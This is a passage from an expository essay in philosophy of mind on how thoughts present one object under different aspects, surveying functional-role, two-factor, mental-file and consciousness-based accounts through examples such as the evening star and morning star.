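For example, suppose Nadia learned that a probe had landed on the evening star and found rock. She would then be almost certain of "The evening star is a planet" but would still reject "The morning star is a planet", so the two sentences have different roles for her even though both are about Venus.

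The definition is precise, but people can't be storing all these probabilities. Harman points out that thirty pieces of evidence, each true or false, can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion. Block adds that such a model describes how people weigh the hypotheses they have, but not how they come up with new ones. He prefers to define roles by causes and effects.

### What belongs to a role

A thought has many causes and effects, and most of its effects have nothing to do with its content. Happy thoughts may be good for the immune system, for example. The functional role that matters for content includes only the causes and effects involved in perceiving, inferring, deciding and acting. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes only what affects human dining or results from it, and not what herring eat or flee from.

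He illustrates this with a symbol in the head, "→", which joins "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". The symbol means "if … then" if it has effects like these:

- With "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- With "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".
- With the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

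The role also includes what would happen in situations that never arise, as Block (1998) makes explicit in *Semantics, conceptual role*. Most people have never combined the thoughts that herring swim and that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. They would still accept "Herring swim and Napoleon lost at Waterloo" if asked, and this readiness is part of what they mean by "and".

### Defining several terms at once

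Many terms don't seem to have definitions of their own. A student who begins Newtonian mechanics meets "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, and no phrase in her old vocabulary is equivalent to any of them. She learns how they relate to one another and how to calculate correctly with them. Defining terms by their roles could be circular, with "force" explained by "mass" and "mass" by "force". A method that goes back to Frank Ramsey, and that David Lewis later developed, avoids this circularity.

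Suppose the ewe's state D is one of three states in a small system. The other two are L and G, and the letters are only labels. A complete theory of the system has five clauses:

1. A dog-like shape in view causes D.
2. A lamb's bleat causes L.
3. D without L makes her run away.
4. D and L together cause G.
5. G makes her turn round and stamp.

Now replace the three labels with variables. The theory then says that there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that a dog-like shape causes *x*, a bleat causes *y*, *x* without *y* makes her run, *x* and *y* together cause *z*, and *z* makes her stamp. If T(*x*, *y*, *z*) stands for all of this, one can define D as follows:

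> D is the state *x* for which there are states *y* and *z* such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*).

The definitions of L and G have the same form. None of the three labels appears in any of the definitions, which refer only to shapes, sounds, movements and causation. The definitions leave open what the states are made of, so a different kind of animal could have D if something in it played the same role. The method does require that only one set of states fits the theory. G still has a role in a ewe that has never met a dog while her lamb was bleating, because clauses 4 and 5 cover what would happen if she did.

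The first clause does not specify where the role begins. If it begins with the image in the ewe's eye, and the stamping counts only as a movement of her legs, then the role stops at her skin. Philosophers call such roles "short-armed", and Block uses them in his account. Harman uses "long-armed" roles, which extend to things outside the body, including things in the past and future. For him, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in seeing red objects. On his view, D's role would begin with the dogs themselves.

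### What Block asks of a theory

Block lists eight things that a theory of meaning should explain if it is to be useful to psychology. He admits that he chose them to favor his functional-role theory, so its success in explaining them is not strong evidence for it by itself. But explaining several of them would improve any theory of content.

| What a theory should explain | Block's answer |
|---|---|
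| How meaning relates to reference and truth | A term's role settles what sort of connection it needs to an object, and the thinker's surroundings settle which object it is |
| What makes an expression meaningful | "Cat" has a role of the right kind and "glurg" does not |
| Why one mark can have different meanings in different systems | A mark's role depends on the system that uses it |
| How the meaning of a sentence relates to its words | A word's role is its contribution to the roles of sentences |
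| How grasping a meaning can make a difference to the brain | Grasping a meaning is having a state with certain causes and effects |
| How the meaning of thoughts relates to that of printed words | Printed words take on the roles of the inner representations that readers associate with them |
| How knowing, learning and using a word relate to its meaning | To learn a word is to come to use it in the right role |
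| Why one part of meaning matters for reference and another for explaining behaviour | Roles explain behaviour, and connections to the world fix reference |

What a string of letters or a picture represents depends partly on what uses it. A device that reads every other letter of "CDAOTG" gets "CAT" if it starts with the first letter and "DOG" if it starts with the second. Similarly, a drawing of an equilateral triangle can represent triangles in general if whatever uses the drawing ignores the fact that its sides are equal. Block uses the triangle example against psychologists who argue that abstract concepts can't be images because images are too specific.

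Block's account of learning responds to an argument of Fodor's. Fodor held that people learn a word by guessing at its definition in terms they already have. But few words have definitions, so someone learning "chase" must guess that it means the same as some single term already in the mind. Fodor concluded that nearly all concepts are innate, including those of zippers and mesons. Block rejects the premise that learning a word requires finding a definition. The physics student learned "force" by learning to use it. If words can be learned this way, the concept of a zipper need not be innate. This doesn't show how people actually learn, and Block allows that they might still learn new words by linking them to old ones.

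Functional roles are perhaps most attractive as explanations of behaviour. If Ned Block thinks "I am about to be run over", he will jump out of the way. But if he believes that he is Napoleon, he might think "Ned Block is about to be run over" and stay where he is. Both thoughts are about the same man and the same danger, so what they are about can't explain the difference in behaviour. The role of "I" can explain it, because thoughts containing "I" are connected to the thinker's own movements.

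This explanation can seem empty. If a tendency to cause jumping is part of what makes a thought the thought it is, then saying that the thought caused the jump adds little more than that something with that tendency caused it. Block answers that biologists once identified genes only by their effects and still used them to explain those effects. A sickle-cell gene causes anaemia in people with two copies and protects against malaria in people with one copy and a normal gene, so one effect is evidence for a gene that explains the other. Biologists also later found the DNA. Thoughts, like genes, have several effects, since they influence speech and planning as well as jumping. The comparison with DNA depends on whether a representation such as "cat" has a stable physical form in the brain, which Block presents as a hope.

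### If every link counts

Suppose Ana infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and Ben does not. If every inference is part of a concept's role, and role fixes content, they have different concepts of a tiger. In the small system above, a change to clause 4 likewise alters the roles of all three states. Field's definition is especially strict, since a difference in confidence given a single *C* is enough for a difference in role. The thesis that a representation's content depends on its links to all the others is called holism.

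No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so holism seems to imply that no two people share a concept. They could then never disagree, because Ana's "Tigers are dangerous" and Ben's "Tigers are not dangerous" would be about different things. Ben couldn't change his mind about tigers either, since accepting that they are dangerous would give him a new concept. A psychological generalisation about everyone who believes that tigers are dangerous would cover at most one person. Indication accounts avoid these problems, since on them Aristotle could think about the stars even though his theories about them were false.

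Some defenders accept holism. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, holds that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. Others try to limit which inferences count toward meaning. The inference from "tiger" to "animal" seems to belong to the concept, unlike the inference to "dangerous". The traditional explanation is that the first inference is analytic, or valid because of meaning alone. But W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates truths of meaning from well-established facts. Sellars also blurred the line by counting the inference from smoke to fire among the moves of a language.

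An account that includes too few inferences in a concept's role may also fail to distinguish it from other concepts. If the roles of "cat" and "dog" include only inferences like the one to "animal", the two concepts have the same role. Block points out that adding that cats are feline and dogs are canine doesn't solve this, because "feline" and "canine" would also need different roles.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore conclude that functional-role accounts lead to holism if, as Quine argued, there is no line between inferences that are valid because of meaning and those that aren't. Block replies that an inference can help to fix a role without being valid because of meaning. For example, eighteenth-century chemists' belief that burning things gave off phlogiston was central to how they used the word "phlogiston", even though it was false. Paul Horwich proposes that a word's role is fixed by the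 rules that explain the rest of its use, and Christopher Peacocke proposes that it is fixed by the inferences that thinkers find compelling without further argument. Both proposals are easy to apply to "and", but it is far less clear which rules or inferences would qualify for "tiger".

The other main reply is to drop the requirement that meanings be exactly the same. Block suggests that meanings may be more or less similar along many dimensions, just as belief comes in degrees. Ana's and Ben's concepts would then be similar enough for them to disagree about tigers and for psychologists to generalise about them.

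According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore reply that similarity presupposes the sameness it was supposed to replace. To find out how similar Ana's and Ben's concepts are, one counts the inferences they share. Both infer "animal" from "tiger", but this is the same inference only if they mean the same by "animal", and according to holism they don't. If one says instead that their concepts of an animal are similar, one has to count the inferences they share about animals, which raises the same problem.

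One solution is to compare whole systems by their structure, starting from the inputs and outputs. This would work for two ewes with the five-clause system, because one could match the states that dog-like shapes cause in each without assuming anything about what those states mean. It is harder with people, whose inputs can differ greatly. Fodor's example is Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood, so her thoughts about water lacked the connections with sight and sound that most people's have. Block answers that she and others were thinking about the same stuff. That may be right, but it relies on reference and doesn't measure how similar the roles of their thoughts were. Block offers no such measure and says that the theory needs one before anyone can properly evaluate it.

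Another way to resist holism is to deny that content is identical to role. In an essay also called *Conceptual Role Semantics*, Mark Greenberg and Harman point out that roles may determine contents without being contents. Ana's role and Ben's could then determine the same content, just as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 have the same total. But anyone who holds this view has to explain which roles determine which contents, and a list of inferences doesn't explain that.

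Fodor and Lepore also argue that roles don't combine the way meanings do. People who know what "rattling" and "snake" mean can understand "rattling snake" the first time they hear it. But someone who thinks that snakes are especially dangerous when they rattle might infer "dangerous" from "rattling snake", and this inference doesn't depend on what she infers from either word alone. A theorist who counts only some inferences as part of a word's role can exclude this one. A holist can include it in the roles of both words, as Block suggests, by defining a word's role as the set of all inferences to and from sentences that contain it. The role of the phrase then follows trivially from the roles of its words. But this doesn't explain how anyone understands a new phrase, and Block says it isn't meant to.

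### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam raised the other major objection in 1975. He described a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but a compound he called XYZ. People there call it "water", drink it and put out fires with it. Someone on Earth who knows no chemistry has a twin on this planet who is physically just like her. (Human bodies are largely water, so the twins can't be exact duplicates, but philosophers usually set this aside.) When the Earth woman thinks "Water is wet", she is thinking about H2O, while her twin uses the same words to think about XYZ. Everything inside the skin plays the same role in both women, so those roles don't determine what their thoughts are about.

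The objection concerns reference in general. In 1978 Fodor made a related complaint about theories that explain meaning by how a computer handles symbols. Suppose the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" were a set of instructions for finding that sentence in a library book. The sentence would then be about a book rather than Napoleon. Adding more symbols would not help, because the search would lead only to other symbols.

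Block accepts that short-armed roles don't fix reference, so his two-factor theory adds a second component of meaning that does. He still thinks that a term's role determines what kind of connection it must have to an object. Suppose historians discovered that Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did, and was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most people would conclude that Moses existed but didn't do those things. This reflects how they use the name, which refers to whoever is at the start of the right causal chain, whether or not he fits the stories. Similarly, "water" has the same role for both twins, but that role, together with where each twin lives, makes the word refer to H2O for one and XYZ for the other.

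Block also argues that psychology needs what the twins share. If their clothes caught fire beside a swimming pool, both would jump in, and it would be strange to explain the two jumps differently. He also imagines a bus carrying travellers from both planets who have the same genes and have had the same sensory stimulation. The Earth travellers want water, and the others want XYZ. A psychologist who counted these as different desires would have to attribute the difference to something that had never affected any traveller's proteins or synapses.

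This is a good reason to classify the twins together when explaining what they do, but it doesn't show that what they share is a kind of content. Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", arguing that taking the colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness, and taking the connection to the world away from content may leave nothing with content. Block considers this a dispute about words, and is willing to say that role is only one of the things that determine meaning. But the dispute matters for a theory of aspects, because an aspect is a way of presenting an object, and a role that isn't about anything doesn't obviously present anything.

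Harman's long-armed roles avoid the problem, since the Earth woman's role for "water" includes dealings with H2O and her twin's includes dealings with XYZ. But it is hard to say which dealings count. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home that he is surrounded by water. If the role of his word depended on what he is dealing with at that moment, the message would be true, but Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false. He therefore says that the role depends on the substance the astronaut normally refers to with the word. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and know of no difference between them except their names. For these people, Harman includes experts' use of "elm" in the word's role.

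Block suspects that these additions turn long-armed roles into an ordinary theory of reference under another name. Someone can also refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him and misunderstanding most of it. To explain this, Harman's roles would have to include a causal chain running through many speakers back to Aristotle himself, much like the chains that causal theories of reference describe for names. The part of such a role inside the body would be the short-armed role. Block thinks the difference between Harman's view and a two-factor theory is only verbal unless Harman can show that his account of the part outside the body is something other than a causal theory of reference.

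## Accounts that combine indication and functional role

Nadia has two representations of Venus, and neither kind of account explains them well on its own. Indication gives both the same content, and a functional role limited to what happens inside her doesn't determine which planet she is thinking about. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore call the indication approach the Old Testament of semantics and the functional-role approach the New. They say that cases like Nadia's are the basic objection to the Old, and that holism is an unwelcome consequence of the New.

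An obvious compromise is to say that a relation to the world, such as indication, determines which object a representation is about, while something inside the thinker determines the aspect under which it presents that object. An example in *Content for psychology* supports this idea. Mary and Joan sit in different burger bars that look exactly alike, and each thinks "This table is greasy." They think of their tables in the same way, but Mary's thought could be true and Joan's false, if Mary's table is greasy and Joan's is only wet. Nadia, by contrast, thinks of one object in two ways. If object and aspect can vary separately, it is reasonable to look for separate explanations of them.

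Gareth Evans and John McDowell hold that a way of thinking of a particular object can't exist without that object. On their view, someone who hallucinates a cat and thinks "That cat is lost" only seems to have a thought. This is hard to believe, since the person might then search the garden, and a thought about a cat would explain the search.

### Two-factor theory

Ned Block's two-factor theory is probably the best-known account of this kind, and Brian Loar and Colin McGinn published similar theories in 1982. Block calls a representation's short-armed role its "narrow meaning", and its connection to objects and truth conditions its "wide meaning". In his example, "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" have the same wide meaning, because both names refer to the same Roman orator, but different narrow meanings.

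Block leaves open what the connection to the world is. It could be a causal chain of the kind that links a name to its bearer, but he also lists indication as a candidate. A defender of indication could therefore accept the whole theory by adding functional roles to indication. Dretske mocked the hope of getting meaning from processing alone, comparing it to turning the crank of an ice-cream maker with no cream in it. Block replies that his theory includes the missing ingredient, a connection to the world, as well as functional role.

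In McGinn's version, as Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, describes it, the content of a thought is an ordered pair. One member is a truth condition, which comes from what the thought's parts refer to, and the other is a role. McGinn's reason for having two is that representations do two jobs. They stand for things in an organism's surroundings, and they steer what the organism does. If *E* and *M* are the two roles in Nadia's case, the pairs are:

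> "The evening star is a planet": ⟨Venus is a planet, *E*⟩
>
> "The morning star is a planet": ⟨Venus is a planet, *M*⟩

Nadia accepts the first thought and rejects the second. She must be wrong about one of them, because they have the same truth condition. But she can't discover this by reflection, since her reasoning depends on functional roles, and nothing in *E* leads her to *M*. The theory explains how she can be both mistaken and rational.

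In Loar's version, as Block describes it, functional roles can belong to whole beliefs, so thoughts don't have to be sentences in an inner language. Two of Nadia's beliefs could differ in role even if nothing in her brain worked like a name.

Functional roles usually explain behaviour better than reference does, but Block points out that the reverse is sometimes true. Suppose Fred avoids wide open spaces however he thinks of them. To predict that he will take the side street, one needs to know that the other route crosses an open space, but not whether he thinks of that space as "Copley Square" or just as "that".

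In 1987 Fodor hoped to say very little about the inner factor. He defined the narrow content of a thought as a function from the thinker's surroundings to a truth condition. The thought "Water is wet" has one truth condition on Earth and another on Twin Earth, and its narrow content is whatever yields both. *Content for psychology* objects that this definition doesn't separate thoughts finely enough. Someone who doesn't know what the singer Pavarotti looks like can watch him on television and believe "That man is fat" while doubting "Pavarotti is fat", so an account of content for psychology has to separate the two thoughts. A natural way to do so is to describe how each connects with the thinker's other thoughts, but Fodor was unwilling to do that because he thought it would lead to holism.

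### Symbols that differ only in form

Fodor next proposed, in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), that Frege cases are exceptions to psychological laws. These laws hold only for the most part, because a malfunction in the brain can always interfere, and perhaps having two unconnected representations of one thing is such a malfunction. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, argues that these cases are far too common to be treated as exceptions. People sitting outdoors in Harvard Square see passers-by whom they know by name but not by sight. Heck once looked out of a study window at a cat and took a minute or two to realise that it was Joe, an indoor cat who had escaped. Recognising something means connecting what one sees with something one already knows about, so a psychology that treats such cases as malfunctions can't explain recognition.

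Fodor gave up this proposal too. He later held that an aspect is a symbol. On this view, Nadia has two symbols in her language of thought, written here as EVENING STAR and MORNING STAR. Both have Venus as their content because of how they are connected to Venus, but they are different symbols, just as "Cicero" and "Tully" are different words.

This fits Fodor's view of thinking as computation. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes Fodor's condition that mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of representations. A word processor searching a history book for "Cicero" will miss sentences that call him only "Tully", because it compares letters and not what the names refer to. In the same way, a process in Nadia's head that looks for sentences containing MORNING STAR won't find EVENING STAR IS A PLANET.

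Fodor also argues for symbols over Fregean senses. A sense is an abstract object that a thinker has to grasp. If someone could grasp one sense in two ways, there could be a Frege case about the sense itself, and explaining it would require further senses. A thinker doesn't have to grasp a symbol in this way, because having it in their head is enough. And since a symbol isn't defined by the inferences it is used in, Nadia can change most of her beliefs about the evening star and still have the same symbol for it.

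### Mental files

For Recanati, the aspect that goes with a name is a mental file, which holds many descriptions at once. Nadia's evening-star file contains "planet" and "bright in the west after sunset", and her morning-star file contains "ordinary star" and "bright in the east before dawn". Defenders of files often add that a file is about the object its information comes from, rather than whatever best fits its entries. On this view, Nadia's morning-star file is about Venus even though "ordinary star" is false of Venus. Here too, a relation to the world fixes the object, while the file provides the aspect.

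Files help explain which inferences a person makes. Nadia can combine two entries in her evening-star file and conclude that some planet is bright after sunset. She can't combine "planet" with "bright before dawn", because the entries are in different files. When an astronomer tells her that there is only one object, she can merge the files and immediately draw several new conclusions. Recanati's man with the burning trousers likewise has a file on himself and another on the man in the mirror. He puts the information that the trousers are burning in the mirror file, but only the file on himself is connected to beating out flames on his own legs.

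It is less clear whether the aspect is the file or its contents. If the aspect is the contents, every new entry changes it, and the account becomes holistic again. If the aspect is the file, two files with identical entries are two aspects. That seems right in Kripke's case of a man who takes Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman for different people, but a file that stays the same whatever its contents is very similar to one of Fodor's symbols.

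### How a mind marks two representations as being of the same thing

For two entries to belong to the same file, something in the brain must mark them as being about one object. In *Images of Identity*, Millikan considers several ways the brain could do this.

- In a model she takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, knowledge is like a map with one dot for each individual and lines running from the dots for the facts about them. Someone who learns that two individuals are the same erases one dot and moves its lines to the other.
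- A brain could use duplicates, as a written language does, so that two sentences are about the same person if they contain the same name. It could add an equals sign to connect two different names.
- Neurons that respond to the same object could fire in step, to within thousandths of a second. Neuroscientists have found such synchrony in the visual systems of cats and monkeys.
- Representations of one object could have strong connections between them, so that they light up together like Christmas lights on one string.
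- A representation could point back to an earlier one, as a pronoun does.

Repeating a representation is not enough for recognising an object as the same. Millikan asks us to imagine someone who sees one apple on two occasions, from the same angle and in the same light, and responds in the same way each time. This person hasn't thereby recognised it as the same apple. Conversely, we can follow an object with our eyes and take it to be one thing throughout, although its apparent colour, shape and size change.

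Millikan holds that something counts as a marker of sameness because the system uses it to control a certain kind of inference. Suppose one thing is orange, one is round, one smells sweet and one is within reach. Not much follows unless these are all the same thing, in which case it is probably an orange that one could eat. All such reasoning needs a middle term, an element that two premises share, and to recognise two terms as having the same reference *just is* to be disposed to use them as a middle term. Synchronous firing might be a by-product of seeing one object, so to show that it marks sameness, neuroscientists would have to show that it affects what the animal infers or does.

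A marker can also be wrong. If you cross your fingers in a certain way and something touches one of them, the finger you feel being touched doesn't seem to be the one you see touched. Millikan appeals to natural selection to explain why this is an error. The system evolved to mark touch and sight as being of the same finger only when they are.

Millikan's account describes Nadia's case well. Nadia has two dots for Venus, so "planet" and "bright before dawn" have no middle term in common. But Millikan concludes that the case gives no support to aspects as Frege understood them. On Strawson's model, people who keep track of things properly have one dot for each object and so only one way of thinking of it, however much they know about it. Having two dots usually reflects a temporary failure to identify something. And no two people can think of Venus in the same way, because they would have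 to share a dot. Millikan argues that the other models have the same structure as Strawson's, so they don't support aspects either.

This seems too strong for the equals sign, which leaves both names in place. An astronomer who has known for years that the evening star is the morning star can still look forward to seeing the evening star tonight. But Millikan's account shows that a difference between two representations may require only that the thinker doesn't treat them as being about the same thing.

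### Perception first, then inference

David Chalmers combines the two accounts differently, applying them to different kinds of representation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he agrees that information-based theories suit perception better than abstract concepts. He adds that theories based on how a state is used do better with concepts like democracy, but often leave their content indeterminate. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (2021), he thinks attempts to explain content in natural terms made little progress for two decades after the mid-1990s because philosophers were looking for one theory to cover every kind of representation. Research picked up again when Karen Neander and others offered theories of perceptual content alone, which a second theory could then build on.

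Inference alone does not determine what beliefs are about. Suppose someone's only beliefs are that A is taller than B and that B is taller than C. The letters could stand for three people or three mountains, and every inference would be just as good. But if perception already connects A to a person in the room, that rules out most such reinterpretations.

For Chalmers, the content of a concept outside the perceptual tier depends on how a thinker would apply it to cases that someone describes in more basic terms. We could ask Nadia what the evening star would be if the sky turned out to be arranged in various ways:

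| If it turned out that | "the evening star" would be | "the morning star" would be |
|---|---|---|
| Venus shines both at dusk and before dawn | Venus | Venus |
| Venus shines at dusk and Mercury before dawn | Venus | Mercury |
| Jupiter shines at dusk and Venus before dawn | Jupiter | Venus |

Chalmers calls such a pattern, extended to every possible case, a concept's "primary intension". Nadia's two concepts agree in the first row, the actual case, so both refer to Venus. They differ in the other rows, which explains why she can't work out that they refer to the same planet. The pattern also gives a natural account of why one concept presents Venus as the evening star, since that concept refers in each case to whatever shines at dusk. Chalmers likewise holds that Kripke's character Pierre, who doesn't realise that "London" and "Londres" name one city, has two concepts with different primary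 intensions.

Like other functional-role accounts, the theory must limit which inferences help determine content. Chalmers includes only those a thinker could justify without relying on observation. But whether an inference can be justified this way seems to depend on the content of its premises, which the theory is meant to explain. Chalmers calls this the most serious problem for his view. He therefore looks for a psychological sign that would identify these inferences, such as the thinker's finding them compelling without further support.

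In their simplest form, primary intensions also fail to distinguish some concepts. We can know without looking that a triangle is equilateral exactly when it is equiangular, so the two concepts apply to the same triangles in every case, and the carpenter's two ways of thinking about the frame have the same primary intension. To distinguish them, Chalmers suggests adding structure to the intensions or counting fewer inferences.

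In the later paper, Chalmers says that "something like information" has the central role in the perceptual tier. In the earlier one, he doubts that information or any other natural relation is enough, and suspects that people are directly acquainted with colours and other qualities in experience.

### Whether aspects belong to content

A belief's content determines what would make the belief true. Nadia's belief that Venus is a planet would be true under the same conditions whether she thinks of Venus as the evening star or as the morning star. This is a reason to leave aspects out of content altogether. Leaving them out would also make agreement easy to explain, since an astronomer who knows a lot about Venus and a child who knows little could believe exactly the same thing about it.

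Heck tests this idea on a man called Fred, who reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. Fred admires Twain's books but isn't much affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and he is very upset, because Sam was a neighbour he was fond of. Sam Clemens was Mark Twain. On what Heck calls the naive view, a belief is just a relation between a person and a content made up of objects and properties. On this view, Fred already believed that Sam had died when he read the paper, so nothing he came to believe at the grocer's can explain his grief.

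Heck concludes that Fred did acquire a new belief at the grocer's, but denies that it must have a new content. Fred could have two beliefs with the same content, much as he could have two copies of a book. The worry is that if psychological explanations are meant to appeal to content, and Fred's beliefs have the same content, then the explanation of his grief may seem to appeal to some fact about his brain instead. Heck argues that it doesn't, and that the explanation can still be psychological.

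Most philosophers who leave aspects out of content say that belief relates a person, a content, and a "guise" under which the person takes the content. Heck asks why we shouldn't count the guise as part of the content. Appealing to guises is also suspiciously easy, since someone could claim that the only contents are the two truth values and that all other differences between beliefs are differences of guise. Heck thinks this extreme view fails, but anyone who limits content to objects and properties has to explain why content includes exactly those.

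Soames, in *Linguistic Cognition, Understanding, and Millian Modes of Presentation*, explains how two thoughts can represent the same thing in different ways. The title says "Millian" because John Stuart Mill held that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence means. Soames treats a proposition as an act, such as predicating a property of an object, and one can perform the same act in more specific ways. When he arrived at Princeton in 1980, he met a distinguished gentleman whom people called Peter Hempel. Months later he found out that this was the famous philosopher Carl Hempel. Thinking that Hempel was a famous philosopher while identifying him by the name "Carl Hempel" is one act, and thinking it while identifying him by the name "Peter Hempel" is another. Both acts represent the same man as having the same property, so they are true in the same circumstances, but someone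 can perform one without performing the other.

Not every way of performing the act yields a new proposition. If someone thinks about Hempel while dancing, the dancing doesn't yield one, because it isn't a means of identifying Hempel. Using a name also doesn't involve saying anything about the name. "Carl Hempel was a famous philosopher" could have been true even if no one had ever called him "Carl Hempel".

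These modes of presentation differ from Fregean senses, which determine an object by themselves. Soames's clearest example is first-person thought. Everyone thinks of themselves in the same first-person way, and whom a thought is about depends on who is thinking it. His theory implies that Nadia believes different things when she accepts "The evening star is a planet" and "The morning star isn't a planet". But each belief is also about Venus, however she identifies it. So she does seem to believe a contradiction at that level, but she is excused because she can't recognise it. Whether aspects belong to content therefore depends partly on whether "content" means what someone believes or how they represent the world as being.

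### What keeps the two factors aligned

If one thing fixes what a symbol refers to and another fixes how a thinker uses it, the reference and the use could in principle fail to match. For example, a symbol could refer to water but have the role of "4". A thinker would add it to "3" to get "7", conclude that it is an even number, and never use it in thoughts about drinking. In Fodor's own example, a thought's causes give it the truth condition that dogs are animals, while its role gives it the truth condition that grass is purple. He argued that nothing in two-factor theory rules out such mismatches.

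Senor replies that Fodor has misdescribed the theory, because the two factors don't each supply a truth condition. McGinn takes truth conditions from reference alone, and for Block neither factor is a complete content by itself, so a role can't contradict a truth condition. Senor agrees that the theory would be hopeless if each factor did supply its own truth condition. If only one of the two conditions had to hold, a traveller on Twin Earth who pointed at a lake of XYZ and thought "That's water" could be right, when in fact the thought is false. If both had to hold, then in some cases H2O's being wet wouldn't be enough to make "Water is wet" true. And if the two conditions were always the same, there would be no need for two factors.

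This removes the contradiction but leaves the strange symbol, whose single truth condition concerns water but whose role makes no sense for water. Block's view is more helpful. He holds that a term's role determines what *kind* of connection fixes its reference. People use "water" for whatever stuff fills their lakes and taps, so the word gets its reference from samples. Nobody uses "4" this way, so a symbol with its role wouldn't refer to water, however often water caused it.

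Milder mismatches remain possible. A symbol could have the role of "water" but be connected to gin. A good theory shouldn't rule out every mismatch, because people do have badly mistaken ideas about things. Nadia's morning-star representation, for example, has a role suited to an ordinary star but is connected to a planet. Role and reference should match roughly and most of the time, and ordinary causes ensure that they do. Water produces the sights and tastes that figure in the role of "water", and most of the information in a person's file on a thing comes from dealings with that thing.

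A critic can reply that these are only facts about how minds usually develop, and that a theory of content should also cover creatures for which they don't hold. A two-factor theorist could say that when the mismatch is extreme enough, the creature isn't thinking anything, although it would be hard to say how extreme it must be. Chalmers's theory doesn't need this addition, because on his theory a concept refers to whatever its primary intension picks out in the thinker's actual surroundings. This rules out a mismatch between reference and primary intension, but only if his account of which inferences count succeeds.

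### A difference only in the vehicle

Two copies of a map printed in different blues show the lake in the same way. The same seems to be true of two symbols in Nadia's head. They differ in something like shape, but that is a difference in the vehicle. This objection applies most directly to Fodor, for whom the two symbols have the same content and differ in nothing else that matters.

Devitt sharpens the objection by distinguishing a symbol's formal properties from its syntactic ones. Formal properties are physical properties that the symbol has in itself, such as the shape of ink, the settings of switches or the arrangement of neurons. Syntactic properties, such as being a noun, depend on the symbol's relations to other symbols in the system. The two can vary separately, since a written sentence and a spoken one can have the same syntax but nothing physical in common. Fodor uses "formal"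 and "syntactic" as rough synonyms, so it isn't clear which sort of property makes EVENING STAR and MORNING STAR different symbols.

If aspects are distinguished by the physical type of the representation, the objection succeeds. A thinker whose brain stored one name in two slightly different firing patterns would have two aspects, which is like counting a word printed in two fonts as two words. Two people whose brains encoded "evening star" differently could never think of Venus under the same aspect.

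Fodor's account works better if the difference between symbols lies in how the system treats them. Nadia has two symbols for Venus because she doesn't use them as a single middle term in inference, which is Millikan's test. A difference in font would then not make symbols distinct unless some process responded to it. This makes inference part of what an aspect is, which Fodor wanted to avoid, but only a small part. Whether Nadia treats two symbols as the same doesn't depend on everything she believes about Venus, so holism doesn't follow.

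This explains why she has two representations, but not why one presents Venus as the evening star and the other as the morning star. Suppose a fault in Nadia's brain copied her evening-star symbol, along with everything connected to it, and then kept her from ever using both copies in the same inference. By Millikan's test she would have two symbols, but it would be odd to say that she now thought of Venus in a new way, since both copies would present it as the bright planet in the west at dusk. A two-factor theorist can say that the copies share their links to dusk and the west, and a defender of files can say that they share their entries. Fodor could insist that the copies are two aspects, because she might come to accept something with one and reject it with the other. This would account for every Frege case, but an aspect would then be just whatever keeps two of a person's thoughts apart,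 rather than a way in which Venus appears to her.

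## Accounts that tie aspects to consciousness

When Nadia sees Venus at dusk, it appears to her as a bright point low in the west. Symbols and files can distinguish two of her thoughts, but a system could apparently have either without anything appearing to it. John Searle thinks such accounts leave this out. He argues that a state can present something under an aspect only if it is conscious or can become conscious, which he calls the "connection principle".

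### Searle's argument

Searle starts by distinguishing real intentionality, a state's being about something, from the merely apparent kind. Water flowing downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were working out the easiest route, but nobody thinks it really wants anything. Searle insists that unconscious beliefs and desires do have real intentionality. A man in dreamless sleep really believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and a son may really hate his father without knowing it. If such attributions weren't literally true, they couldn't explain what people do.

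Real beliefs and desires have aspects even when they are unconscious. While Nadia is asleep, she still believes that the evening star is a planet and that the morning star isn't. So something about her must make one of these beliefs present Venus as the evening star, even though nothing is appearing to her.

Searle argues that behaviour can't determine the aspect under which someone represents an object. Whatever a thirsty man does to get water also gets him H2O. If we ask him, he may say yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H2O?" But his answers reveal the aspect only if he means by these words what we mean by them, and behaviour can't guarantee that.

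Searle says the same about neurons. He imagines a "brain-o-scope" that lets a scientist see from a man's brain state that he wants water and not H2O. To infer this, the scientist would need a law that connects the man's pattern of neural firing with the desire, because the description of the pattern doesn't itself mention water or H2O.

Yet while Nadia is in dreamless sleep, Searle says, her beliefs consist only of neurons and their activity. He thinks her belief can still have its aspect only because her brain is able to produce a conscious thought in which Venus appears as the evening star. On his view, to attribute an unconscious belief to someone is to describe a state of their brain by the conscious thoughts it can cause. Similarly, we call a liquid bleach because it can whiten cloth, even while it sits in a cupboard.

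Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Unconscious beliefs and desires are genuinely intentional.
2. Whatever is genuinely intentional has an aspect.
3. So unconscious beliefs and desires have aspects.
4. They don't have their aspects intrinsically, that is, just by being the states they are.
5. So they derive their aspects from something else.
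6. The only possible source is the fact that, if the state were conscious, it would have that aspect intrinsically.
7. So every unconscious belief or desire could be conscious.

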